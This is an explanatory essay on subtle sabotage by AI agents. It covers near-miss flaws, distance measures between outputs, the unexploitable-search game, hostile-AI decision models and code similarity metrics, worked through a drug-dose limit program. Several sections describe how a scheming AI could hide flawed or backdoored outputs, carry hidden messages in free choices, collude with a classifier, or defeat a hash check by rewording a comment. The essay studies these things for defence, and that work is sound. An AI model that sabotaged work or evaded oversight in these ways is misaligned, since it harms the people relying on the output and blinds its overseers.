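# Distance between actions and the definition of subtle sabotage

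## What are a near-miss failure and a distance between outputs?

A near-miss failure is a bad piece of work that differs very little from a good one. For example, an otherwise correct program might have one wrong character, or an otherwise accurate summary of a medical study might leave out one qualification. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, care about these failures because a system with bad aims could produce them on purpose and the person checking the work may well miss them.

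Calling a bad output "close" to a good one assumes some way of measuring closeness. One can count the characters that differ, compare what two programs do when they run, or compare what two sentences would lead a reader to believe. These measures often disagree, and whether an argument about subtle sabotage holds can depend on which one is used.

### The task and its two scores

An agent (a person or an AI system) receives a task x and returns an output y. The output space Y is the set of all outputs the agent could have returned. For a programming task, Y contains every text that fits in the file, and most of these texts are gibberish. An overseer (a person, a model or an automatic procedure) gives the output a score, called the visible reward R(x, y). The true value V(x, y) is how good the output actually is, whether or not the overseer can tell. When the task is fixed, R(y) and V(y) are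 short for R(x, y) and V(x, y).

*Unexploitable Search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) starts from much the same picture. It considers an agent that earns nearly the best reward anyone could get in practice, and asks whether that agent can also serve a secret second goal. In the paper's example, researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run first. The system gives sound advice but consistently leaves out problems that the researchers have overlooked, so R is high and V is low. A commenter on the post objected that an overseer who compared this advice with advice that mentioned the problems would prefer the latter, so the reward was never near its maximum. The commenter is right if the overseer can recognise the problems once someone points them out, but we can't assume that the overseer can.

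*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), attributes the gap between R and V partly to human judges, who see only some of what matters or lack the time to check it. Developers also train reward models to imitate human judgments, so that no person has to score every output, and these models make further errors on unfamiliar material. A reward model may, for instance, learn to favour a certain style or length of answer, as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) points out. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) attributes some of the gap to the user's request. Users have far more in mind than they type, including options they have already rejected, so an agent can follow the prompt to the letter while violating what they meant.

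*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the gap as R − V, in this report's notation, and uses the term reward hacking when R is much larger than V. Subtraction only makes sense if both scores are on the same scale, and a reviewer's thumbs-up and a patient's survival are not. A 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, surveyed in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), needs only rankings. A visible reward is "hackable" if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing outputs) strictly above another that is actually strictly better. Skalse and colleagues also proved that such pairs exist for any non-trivial proxy. The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the good and bad outputs are or whether a particular overseer would notice the difference.

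### Two examples and their harmless twins

Suppose a hospital wants a program that refuses any single dose of a certain drug above 40 milligrams. A good output would be:

```
limit = 40

def check(dose):
    if dose > limit:
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

If one zero is added, so that the first line reads `limit = 400`, the program still runs and still refuses a dose of 1,000 milligrams, but it now allows doses between 40 and 400 milligrams. The harmless version comes from a different edit to the good program, which renames the variable `limit` to `limit_mg` in both places where it occurs. This edit adds six characters and doesn't change what the program does.

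Hospitals rely on checks like this one. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) tested dose limits for the infusion pumps of a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. Staff had reported 21 errors or near-errors with infusion rates over two years. Six came from a misplaced decimal, and five of those gave a tenfold rate. The researchers set each upper limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, and all 32 of their simulated tenfold errors then set off an alert. If such a limit had an extra zero, it would be 11 times the highest usual dose, and a tenfold error on any usual dose would not set off an alert.

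Their limits were soft, meaning a nurse can override them, while the toy program has a hard limit. Hard limits also matter in practice. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* counted 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum between 2014 and 2016. Reviewers examined 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were genuine discrepancies.

The other example is a sentence from a clinical trial summary, "The drug reduced deaths in patients under 65." Removing "under 65" turns it into a claim about patients of every age, which the trial does not support. The broader claim might be true, but a doctor who relies on it to treat 80-year-olds has no evidence from this trial that the drug will help them. A harmless rewording is "Among patients younger than 65, the drug lowered the number of deaths," which moves or replaces every word but makes the same claim.

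Language models drop limits of this kind unprompted. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One trial had found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and called the drug effective and safe. For 100 medical articles that also had summaries by human experts, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts, so the rates are a poor guide to current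 systems. Peters told Live Science, for *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalisation can look harmless or even helpful until the reader realises that the meaning has changed.

### When is a miss near?

Patrick Winston was already using the term "near miss" in AI in 1970, for examples that speed up a machine's learning of a concept because they only just fall outside it. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) describe his arch example in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*. Two pillars with a gap between them and a block across the top make an arch. If the pillars touch, the structure is a near miss, whereas a tower of cubes is a far miss.

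Rabold and colleagues then try to define the idea formally. They take a rule, such as "A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B", change it minimally, and search a family tree of ten people for those who fit the changed rule but not the original. Replacing "male" with "female" gives a grandmother. Replacing both occurrences of "parent" with "child" gives a grandson, and they count this double replacement as minimal too. They write that what counts as minimal depends on the domain, and the user of their algorithm picks the permitted replacements.

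(Hospitals use the phrase differently. In patient safety, a near miss is an error that staff catch before it does harm, and Kuitunen and colleagues use it in that sense.)

If d(y, z) is the distance between any two outputs y and z, then a bad output z is a near miss when some good output y satisfies d(y, z) ≤ r, where r is a chosen radius. This definition doesn't specify d, r, or how low V must fall before an output counts as bad. Pfau and Irving need the idea for their symmetric solutions assumption, which is that every bad output has a good one nearby with about the same visible reward. It would hold, for example, if every bad output were a good one with subtle flaws that someone could remove without changing much else. Pfau and Irving concede that a more detailed analysis would have to formalise "near".

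The usual starting point is to require that d be a metric. A metric gives every pair of outputs a number and obeys these rules for all outputs y, z and w:

- An output is at distance zero from itself: d(y, y) = 0.
- Different outputs are a positive distance apart: if y ≠ z, then d(y, z) > 0.
- Direction makes no difference: d(y, z) = d(z, y).
- A detour is never shorter than the direct route: d(y, w) ≤ d(y, z) + d(z, w). This is the triangle inequality.

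The Hamming distance is a metric that counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. It is 1 between "40" and "90", 1 between "90" and "95", and 2 between "40" and "95". Because "40" and "400" have different lengths, comparing them requires a distance that also counts added and deleted characters, and by that measure they are 1 apart.

These rules exclude very little. For example, let d(y, z) be 1 when y and z differ and 0 when they are the same. This is a valid metric, called the discrete metric. With r = 1, every bad output, including gibberish, is a near miss as long as at least one good output exists, while with r = ½, no bad output is. So others can't check a claim that a failure is a near miss unless it specifies a distance and a radius.

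A pseudometric obeys all of these rules except that different things may be at distance zero. For example, the distance between two dose programs could be the number of doses on which their answers differ, counting every whole number of milligrams from 1 to 1,000. The good program and its renamed twin are then at distance 0, although their texts differ. The good program and the version with the extra zero are at distance 360, because they disagree on every dose from 41 to 400. Counting characters reverses the order, putting the dangerous edit at distance 1 and the harmless one at distance 6. So the program with the extra zero is a near miss at a radius of 1 if we count characters, but it is far from any program that enforces the right limit if we count doses. Similarly, dropping two words from the trial sentence changes its claim, while rewriting the whole sentence does not.

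Comparing outputs through something computed from them gives a pseudometric. One example is the difference in visible reward, |R(y) − R(z)|, which puts any two outputs with the same score at distance zero, whatever their true value. The difference in true value, |V(y) − V(z)|, is another, but it rules out near misses because it places a clearly bad output far from every good one by construction.

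### Flaws, honest mistakes and sabotage

Neither V nor d contains any information about why the agent returned what it did, and words for bad work tend not to separate a flaw from its cause. A flaw is whatever in the output makes V lower than it would otherwise be. An honest mistake is a flaw that an agent trying to do the task well would sometimes produce. Sabotage is a deliberate loss of true value, and it is subtle if a given overseer cannot tell it from good work or an honest mistake, though how to make that precise is disputed. The extra zero in the dose program is a flaw whether it was a typing slip or an attempt to poison patients.

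An output alone doesn't reveal intent. If a tired programmer and a saboteur both hand in the program with `limit = 400`, their files are identical, so no check that reads only the file can distinguish them. An output can still raise suspicion if honest agents would rarely produce it, but telling these two authors apart requires knowing how the file came about or what else its author has done.

A case from 2003 shows both sorts of evidence. Someone slipped two lines that looked like routine error checking into a copy of the Linux operating system's source code. The code set a user's number to zero (`uid = 0`) instead of comparing it with zero (`uid == 0`), which gives the running program full control of the machine. Dropping one equals sign is a common slip in the C language. Ladd (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, preserves part of the developers' exchange, in which Larry McVoy admits that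 he had missed the difference. Freedom to Tinker's blog post *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) calls it a classic backdoor. The text of the code partly supports that, because the line takes effect only when a program makes a call in a way that should be invalid. However, the Linux team was alerted because the code had appeared without going through the normal approval process.

Regulators of human research face the same difficulty. Research misconduct excludes honest error, but the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) warns that honest error may look like misconduct. A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. According to an article in the National Law Review, recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Recklessness doesn't fit neatly into the scheme above. An agent that knows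 it tends to drop qualifications and doesn't bother to check is not committing sabotage, which has to be deliberate, but it seems too generous to call the result an honest mistake.

With AI systems, it is even harder to say what "deliberate" means. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models overgeneralise because human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers during training, a hypothesis that doesn't require any aim to mislead. AISI lists as an open problem what to do when a model takes a bad action that might be a misunderstanding, and proposes running many variations of the same case to find out whether it was. One wrong limit in one dose program is weak evidence either way. But if a model wrote correct limits for every drug but one across many variations, and got that one wrong by a factor of ten each time, a typing slip would be an unlikely explanation.

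## Why do many possible actions call for a distance when two do not?

Suppose a task has only two possible outputs, one good and one bad. Someone who knows nothing about the task can guess and be right half the time, and learning that one output is bad reveals that the other is good. With N outputs and only one good one, a random guess is right with probability 1/N, and ruling out one bad output raises this to 1/(N − 1). For a thousand outputs, the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.1001%.

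A listener similarly learns less from a lie when there are more options. If an adviser always lies about which of two options is good, a listener who knows this can do the opposite and always be right. With a thousand options, the listener learns only of one to avoid.

If one of two possible outputs is good and the other is bad, the bad one has only one alternative, so there is no need to define a distance between them. A bad output among a thousand has 999 alternatives. Anyone trying to recover the coin toss's guarantee of one half must then specify which good output is paired with which bad one. They usually choose a nearby one, which requires a definition of distance.

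### A worst case with two actions

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how much harm a hostile AI can do when there are only two actions. A designer must decide whether to treat each patient. Treating a patient who benefits is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients benefit but not which ones, and can leave the choice of whom to treat to an AI that either maximises or minimises the designer's payoff. The designer also fixes the share of patients the AI may treat, because that share is easy to audit.

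In one of their examples, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients. The designer lets the AI treat that share of patients and gives it data that may reveal exactly who benefits. A friendly AI then earns 4/9, a hostile one earns −4/9, and treating no one earns 0. They prove that when the designer puts no limit on how revealing the data can be, the possible gain from relying on the AI always equals the possible loss. If the treatment works for 7/10 of patients, for instance, treating everyone is worth 0.4, and relying on the AI could raise this to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1. So a designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should ignore the AI, and one who puts less than half on it should rely on the AI fully.

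A designer can get a better score by limiting the data. Suppose the designer puts 5/8 of the weight on the worst case. With unlimited data and a success rate of 4/9, treating 4/9 of patients gives a weighted score of −1/9, which is worse than treating no one. Now suppose the data can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and the AI may treat only 1/6 of patients. The best case is then 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the weighted score is +1/36.

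Checking the AI's claims against known statistics doesn't remove the danger. In an earlier version of the model, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), the AI reports how some attribute of the patients relates to benefit, and the designer treats the group that benefits more according to the report. Suppose 40% of patients have the attribute, and they are exactly the patients who benefit. A hostile AI can report that nobody with the attribute benefits and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate the designer knows. The designer then treats exactly the patients who don't benefit.

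For a single patient, this model needs no distance because there are only two actions, and one of them is wrong. A designer who discovered the hostile AI in time could swap its lists of patients to treat and patients to leave out. In the example with a success rate of 4/9, the patients it left out include everyone who benefits plus another 1/9 who don't, so treating them instead would earn 1/3. A whole population has a huge number of possible treatment plans, but the payoff is a sum of separate decisions, so counting the wrong decisions measures how bad a plan is. Counting errors doesn't generally work for programs, because one wrong line in several hundred can make all the others worthless.

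More possibilities can also work against a liar. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser who reports honestly with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever message does the most harm. If the world can be in only two states, the advice is useful only if the adviser is honest more than half the time, because otherwise the liar can cancel the honest reports by reversing them. With N states, the threshold can fall as low as 1/N. For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely diseases, and the adviser knows the right one but is honest only 5% of the time. To blur the message, the liar has to spread false reports over 99 wrong answers. The disease the adviser names then has a 5% probability, and each of the others has just under 1%.

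This theorem only establishes that the advice has some value, and a 5% chance of being right isn't much to rely on. The theorem also assumes a listener who weighs the report and then chooses an action. An agent that writes a program instead supplies the action itself. It doesn't have to spread its lies over many answers if it can find one bad program that the overseer accepts.

### Outputs the reward does not choose between

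The share of bad outputs matters if nobody is picking them on purpose. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* illustrates this with the training of an AI system. If half of the systems that training could produce are safe, we have a 50% chance of getting a safe one, because the training process isn't trying to hurt us. But a system that is trying to hurt us searches for harmful actions, so the rarity of such actions does little to protect us.

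One response is to make a possibly hostile agent choose at random. Pfau and Irving's *Unexploitable search* is about the problem of doing this while keeping the visible reward near its practical maximum. A free parameter is anything the reward leaves open, such as the name of a variable or which of two equally good experiments to run. The agent could use its free parameters to serve its secret goal, written as a second reward S, or to hide a message. For example, if a program has 1,024 equally good versions, the agent's choice among them can carry ten bits.

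Pfau and Irving treat sending a hidden message as roughly the more general problem, because an agent that can't send much information through its choices will also find it difficult to steer those choices towards S. They consider only tasks where no single failure is a catastrophe, and worry about choices that serve the same hidden aim across many tasks.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for randomness by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. At the exact optimum of some such schemes, the agent returns each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so it cannot pursue a secret aim. But finding that optimum is probably intractable in most cases. An agent that falls short of it can earn the bonus by varying its variable names while keeping the same backdoor in every program. This works because entropy over texts, like the discrete metric,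 counts any two different texts as equally different.

### The game

Pfau and Irving start with what they call a weak goal, which is to make the probability of a bad output one half. They propose a game between Alice, the agent doing the task, and an opponent called Bob:

1. Bob sees the task and chooses a classifier E, a rule that labels some outputs "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice returns an output y.
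3. If E does not flag y, Alice wins.
4. If E flags y, Bob has to produce an output with similar visible reward that E does not flag. He wins if he can, and otherwise Alice wins.

"Evil" is only a label here, and Bob can attach it to harmless outputs. He can't flag every output, because he would then have no alternative to offer in the last step.

Suppose four outputs earn full marks and Alice must return one of them. Bob does best to flag three and keep the fourth as his alternative. If Alice picks each output a quarter of the time, he wins three rounds in four whichever one he leaves unflagged. If she returns one less often than the others, he leaves that one unflagged and wins more often. Bob must be unpredictable too, because if he left one output unflagged more often than the rest, Alice would return it. So at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both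 choose uniformly at random.

The post describes Bob's equilibrium strategy as a mixture over "singleton classifiers". The proof sketch in the post's footnotes works if each classifier leaves one output unflagged. They can't each flag only one output, as the name could suggest, because under the rules above Bob would gain by flagging more.

At this equilibrium Alice can't favour any hidden aim. If 1% of the outputs with full marks contain a certain backdoor, she returns an output with that backdoor 1% of the time. Pfau and Irving point out that, for players with unlimited computing power, this result is the same as the optimum of the entropy bonus. They hope the game will do better than the bonus when the players' computing power is limited.

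Real models may struggle to play Alice's strategy. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that alignment training, which makes a model more helpful and obedient, also seems to make it easier for a predictable opponent to beat at games such as rock paper scissors. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests newer models on a version of matching pennies, where two players each pick one of two sides and one player wins if the picks match, the other if they differ. An opponent fitted to GPT-6 Luna's past choices earned 23.6% more than the equilibrium payoff. When the model had access to a randomiser, the gain fell to 3.7%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the gain fell from 56.2% to 13.7%.

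A randomiser helps in the two-move game because the model can assign one move to each side of a coin. Nobody can list all the high-reward programs for a realistic task, so Alice would need another way to sample from them evenly.

### Does a good output near every bad one make half of them good?

The game does not refer to true value. If Alice chooses evenly among the outputs with high visible reward, her chance of choosing a good one is the share of those outputs that are good. Pfau and Irving's symmetric solutions assumption is that near every bad output there is a good one with similar visible reward. They write that at least half of Alice's outputs are then good.

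That doesn't follow from the assumption as worded. It gives each bad output a good partner but doesn't stop many bad outputs from having the same partner. Suppose G good outputs and B bad ones earn high visible reward, and each good output is the partner of at most k bad ones. Then B ≤ kG, and the chance that Alice returns a good output is

G / (G + B) ≥ 1 / (k + 1).

For k = 1 this guarantees one half, as Pfau and Irving want. For k = 50 it guarantees about 2%. (This calculation and the ones based on it below are not in the post.)

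It's easy to make k large. Suppose a program has ten independent places that could each be sound or contain a flaw the overseer can't see. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions with the same visible reward, and only one is flawless. Every bad version is within ten edits of the flawless one, and most are within five. The assumption is therefore true if "near" means within ten edits, but a uniform choice among the versions still picks a bad program with probability 1,023/1,024.

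Harmless variation, such as in variable names, doesn't raise the share of programs that are flawless. If each version could also use any of 100 variable names, there would be 100 flawless programs and 102,300 flawed ones, the same proportion as before. The share would rise if each place had more sound forms than flawed ones. With three sound forms and one flawed form at each of the ten places, it would be (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. For half the programs to be flawless, each place would need about 14 sound forms for every flawed one.

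None of this arises when there is one good output and one bad one. No other bad output shares the good one, so k = 1 and a coin toss is right half the time. When only one of N outputs is good, k = N − 1 and the formula gives 1/N, as before.

The formula doesn't contain a distance, so if every bad output has its own good partner, the guarantee is one half however far apart the two are. But distance gives a reason to think the partners exist, since removing a subtle flaw should leave a good output that looks much the same to the overseer. Without this or some other reason, the assumption is an unsupported claim about how many good outputs there are.

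Distance can also limit k. If the good partner must lie within a radius r, then k is at most the number of bad outputs with high visible reward that lie within r of a single good output. In the ten-place program, a radius of one edit gives the flawless version only ten bad neighbours, but the other 1,013 bad versions have no good output within that radius, so the assumption that every bad version has a good partner is false. Widening the radius to ten edits makes the assumption true but raises k to 1,023. A proof that half the outputs are good would need a distance with a radius wide enough to reach a good output from every bad one, yet narrow enough that few bad outputs are within reach of the same good one. Such a distance may not exist for a given task.

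Pfau and Irving expect to need a formal definition of "near" once the analysis limits Alice and Bob's computing power. Such a definition might help because Bob has to propose an alternative when he flags Alice's output, and a limited Bob might be able to repair a line of her program even if he couldn't write a new program of the same quality.

### Limiting Bob to short prompts

Letting Bob choose any classifier would make the game as hard to solve as the entropy bonus, so Pfau and Irving suggest limiting him to classifiers he can express as short prompts. Bob writes a prompt, such as "code that checks every input". A language model then calculates how probable Alice's output is with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes the output less probable, the classifier flags the output.

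An arbitrary renaming of variables has no short description, so Bob can't penalise Alice for preferring one set of names to another, and training doesn't have to randomise the names. If prompts could capture every safety-relevant property while growing only logarithmically with the length of the output, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with entropy over text.

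This restriction amounts to choosing a pseudometric. Let d(y, z) be 1 if some permitted classifier flags one of the two outputs and not the other, and 0 if none does. Two programs that differ only in arbitrary variable names are then at distance 0, which is what we want. But a sound program and a flawed one are also at distance 0 if no short prompt separates them. Pfau and Irving accept this dependence, writing that safety would reduce to the assumption that short prompts can distinguish the distributions that evil outputs belong to. They also warn that if Bob shares Alice's bad aims, the two might collude so that training never explores the outputs it needs to find.

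### Could the game make a good agent worse?

A commenter on the post raised a problem with classifiers that detect harm. Suppose Bob's only useful classifier flags programs with a backdoor. If he always plays it, Alice writes clean programs and he never wins. So he has an incentive to sometimes play the opposite classifier, which flags clean programs.

With only those two classifiers, the game becomes matching pennies. At equilibrium, Bob plays each classifier half the time and Alice writes a backdoor half the time. That meets the weak goal exactly, but an agent that would otherwise have written only clean code has become much worse. The commenter could not see how to get from writing backdoors half the time to almost never writing them, and thought the proposal failed as a result.

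The authors' side first replied that an ideal sampler, which returns outputs in proportion to their reward, would almost always be good. "Always be nice" would then be close to the equilibrium, and "always be evil" would be far from it. The commenter answered that this relies on the same ideal optimum that the restriction to short prompts was meant to avoid. It also assumes that most high-reward outputs are good. That is false for the ten-place program, where the ideal sampler would return a flawed version nearly every time.

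A longer reply was based on the number of classifiers Bob can choose from, very few of which have anything to do with safety. If Alice is benign, he will mostly flag outputs by properties such as which paper a research proposal builds on, and pushing her to vary those does no harm. If she has a secret aim, he will choose classifiers that make her usual outputs lose, so she would find it hard to serve that aim on task after task. A classifier and its opposite are also not on a par, according to the reply, because an output that satisfied many evil classifiers at once would be visibly bad and lose reward.

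This is a reasonable answer to the matching-pennies example, which gives Bob an unrealistically small choice. It is only a heuristic argument, though, and it supports less than the original goal. The reply itself separates three levels of safety:

- Alice's outputs cover most of the reasonable options.
- Her flaws don't all serve the same hidden aim.
- The total probability of a harmful output is low.

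It defends the first two and concedes that the third needs a very strong assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code. An agent that leaves a different random security hole in each program would pass at the second level, but for a company that runs only one of those programs, that is not much better than a deliberate hole.

The authors' side described an experiment that would be convincing. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal in a reasonable number of steps.

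### Staying close to human work instead

The same commenter preferred to keep the agent close to what a person would do. At some points during a task, a human takes over from the agent and continues as effectively and safely as possible. Training then penalises the agent for departing from the human's continuations. To keep the cost down, a second model learns to imitate those continuations, and training compares the agent with that model instead.

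The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent returns outputs with probabilities P(y) and the imitator with probabilities Q(y), it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / Q(y)),

in bits. It compares habits of choosing and not two particular outputs, and it isn't a metric, since swapping P and Q usually changes the result. The penalty is heavy when the agent often does something that the imitator would rarely do.

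The ten-place program shows why this could beat a uniform choice. Suppose a careful human leaves a flaw at each place 1% of the time, independently. An agent that imitates the human exactly then writes a flawless program with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, compared with 0.1% for the uniform choice. But an agent that puts a flaw in one chosen place every time and imitates the human everywhere else incurs a penalty of only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Whether that deters it depends on the weight of the penalty and on how much the agent gains from the flaw.

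Pfau and Irving's side at first objected that such a penalty, like entropy, works on the surface of the text, but withdrew this after reading the commenter's fuller proposal. They still objected that the method depends on people who can do the work. They have in mind AI research at or beyond human level, and don't want to assume a steady supply of humans who can continue it. They said they could imagine preferring the commenter's method if they had cheap access to capable enough people. They would still want to know how many human demonstrations it needs and how quickly it can correct a model that starts out malicious, for example one that imports an insecure package in its first lines.

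The imitator is another weak point. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a learned imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. In unfamiliar situations, a properly uncertain imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and an agent trained to maximise reward will exploit these. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which again requires capable humans.

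### Why hashing the text leaves the content free

Hashing is a standard way in computer science to force a choice to look random. A hash function turns any text into k random-looking bits, and the overseer accepts only outputs whose bits are all zeros, which is about one text in 2ᵏ. The overseer could raise k until the visible reward begins to fall to estimate how many ways there are to earn it.

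Pfau and Irving reject this method because the agent would have no efficient way to find an acceptable output. If a model can vary the spacing, comments and variable names across hundreds of lines of code, k may have to be in the thousands, and the agent cannot try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

A small k fails for a different reason. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, points out that a model can keep rewording its solution until the hash comes out right. If k = 10, a saboteur writing the dose program with the extra zero can keep `limit = 400` and reword a comment until the hash is all zeros, so the restriction affects only the comment. This takes about 1,024 attempts on average, which a computer can make in well under a second.

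AISI concludes that one has to isolate the parts of the solution that need restricting. Hashing what a program does, instead of its text, does not always work. Every good version of the dose program allows the same doses, so a ten-bit hash of that list would have a 1,023/1,024 chance of rejecting all the good versions at once. The hash should apply only to choices that could do harm and that the task leaves open, and to find those one must already know which differences between outputs matter.

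*How to safely use an optimizer* defends a hash constraint in a narrower setting, where dangerous outputs are far rarer than acceptable ones. Suppose a billion outputs are acceptable and a thousand of them are dangerous. A hash that keeps one output in 100,000 leaves about 10,000 acceptable ones, and the chance that any dangerous output survives is only about 1%.

A commenter objected that the proportions are reversed in computer security, where there are far more ways to be insecure than secure. In the commenter's example, an AI's plan for curing cancer uses a database but never mentions changing the default password. The post's author replied that this was ordinary carelessness, which people can guard against, while the hash was meant for outputs that a superintelligent system has optimised to do harm. Such outputs may well be rare, but a saboteur doesn't need them if a near miss is enough.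 In the ten-place program, a hash that keeps one version in 32 leaves about 32 of the 1,024, and the flawless version has only a 1 in 32 chance of being among them.

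## How do measures of distance between programs treat a one-character bug?

Pairing each bad program with a nearby good one requires a way to measure the distance between programs. Software engineers already have several, which they use to mark students' code, catch plagiarism and score the output of language models. Some count character edits, some compare grammatical structure, and some count shared fragments. By each of these measures, the dose-limit program is closer to the dangerous version with an extra zero than to the harmless version with a renamed variable.

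### Character edits

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. To compute it for strings a and b, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. Emptying a string takes one deletion per character, so D(i, 0) = i, and similarly D(0, j) = j. The other values follow from

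D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th character of a is the same as the j-th character of b, and 1 if it isn't. The first option deletes a character, the second inserts one, and the third keeps or replaces one. For "40" and "400", the recursion fills this grid, with the answer in the bottom right corner:

| | (empty) | 4 | 40 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
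| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As before, the extra zero is at distance 1 and the renaming at distance 6. The renaming takes at least six edits because it adds six characters and each edit adds at most one. Any radius that includes the renamed program also includes versions with every limit from 0 to 999,999 milligrams, since six edits can turn "40" into any number of up to six digits.

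Paaßen, Price and colleagues (2018), in *The Continuous Hint Factory*, use edit distances to give hints to students learning to program. They treat every possible program as a point and link two points if a single edit turns one program into the other. The distance between two programs is the length of the shortest route between them. They warn that this distance can differ from the difference in meaning. In a number-guessing exercise, a student could reword the messages to the player without changing what the program basically computes, whereas removing the single block that repeats the guessing would severely change its behaviour.

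### Syntax trees

Before running a program, a computer parses its text into a syntax tree, in which the line `limit = 40` becomes an assignment node with one branch for the name and one for the number. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one tree into another. *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) explains Zhang and Shasha's standard 1989 algorithm and proves that the distance is a metric.

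Spacing, comments and the length of a name or number don't affect this distance. *Statistical investigations into the geometry and homology of random programs* (Sporring and Larsen, 2024) gives the example of a Python program that prints "Hello World". Changing the message to "Goodbye World" takes seven character edits but replaces only one node, so the tree edit distance is 1. The extra zero also replaces one node. The renaming replaces two, because the name occurs twice, so the renamed program is still further from the original than the one with the extra zero. If the program used the variable in 20 places, renaming it would give a distance of 20.

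Trees are also slower to compare. For programs of size N, Paaßen and colleagues give a running time that grows as N² for strings and N⁴ for trees. If the order of a node's branches doesn't matter, as with two instructions that could run in either order, comparing trees is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large ones.

Automatic program repair tools exploit the fact that a bug can be one edit away from correct code. *Program Repair via Direct State Manipulation* (Hu, Evavold and colleagues, 2018) describes a student's program that should return the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. Its loop skips the first number because it starts at `i=1` instead of `i=0`. Correcting this takes a single node edit.

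The nearest program that passes the tests can still be wrong. Given a single test, where the program should return 5 for the list 9, 5, 4, an earlier repair tool leaves the loop alone and adds 4 to the result. This repair takes two node edits and passes the test, but the program would then return 4 for a list of identical numbers, where the gap is 0. So a correct program and an incorrect one, both within two edits of the student's, get the same visible reward. The tool needed two more tests to find the right repair. Hu and colleagues instead let the student correct a variable's value partway through a run, and they combine the syntactic distance with a distance between the two runs. From a single run, their tool correctly repaired 66% of the benchmark programs, while methods that had only the test case repaired none.

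### CodeBLEU

Overlap scores measure how many fragments two programs share. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted one from machine translation to score generated code against a reference program. A token is a word, number or symbol in the code. Their score is a weighted average of the following parts, each of which runs from 0 to 100:

- BLEU, the original translation score, is based on how many of the runs of one, two, three and four tokens also occur in the reference.
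- The weighted match looks at single tokens only, and counts the language's keywords, such as `if`, five times.
- The tree match is the share of the reference's subtrees that occur in the other program, after removing the leaves, which hold the names and values.
- The data-flow match compares which variables get their values from which others, after replacing the variables' names with standard ones.

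The dose program has 18 tokens, counting a quoted word as one and leaving out line breaks. With the extra zero, 17 of the 18 single tokens match the original, along with 15 of the 17 pairs, 13 of the 16 triples and 12 of the 15 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, or 85.8. The renamed program matches on 16, 14, 12 and 10, which gives 77.8. The weighted match is 97.1 for the extra zero and 94.1 for the renaming. The tree and data-flow matches are 100 for both programs, because neither edit changes the structure. With equal weights, the scores are:

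| Measure | Extra zero (`limit = 400`) | Renamed variable (`limit_mg`) |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 1 | 6 |
| Tree edit distance | 1 | 2 |
| CodeBLEU (100 = full match) | 95.7 | 93.0 |
| Doses with a different answer, out of 1,000 | 360 | 0 |

Changing the weights can't make the renaming score higher than the extra zero, because the extra zero scores at least as high on every part. For example, *Out of the BLEU* (2022) restates the formula with a weight of 0.4 on each of the two structural parts. If the n-gram parts share the remaining 0.2 equally, the extra zero scores 98.3 and the renaming scores 97.2.

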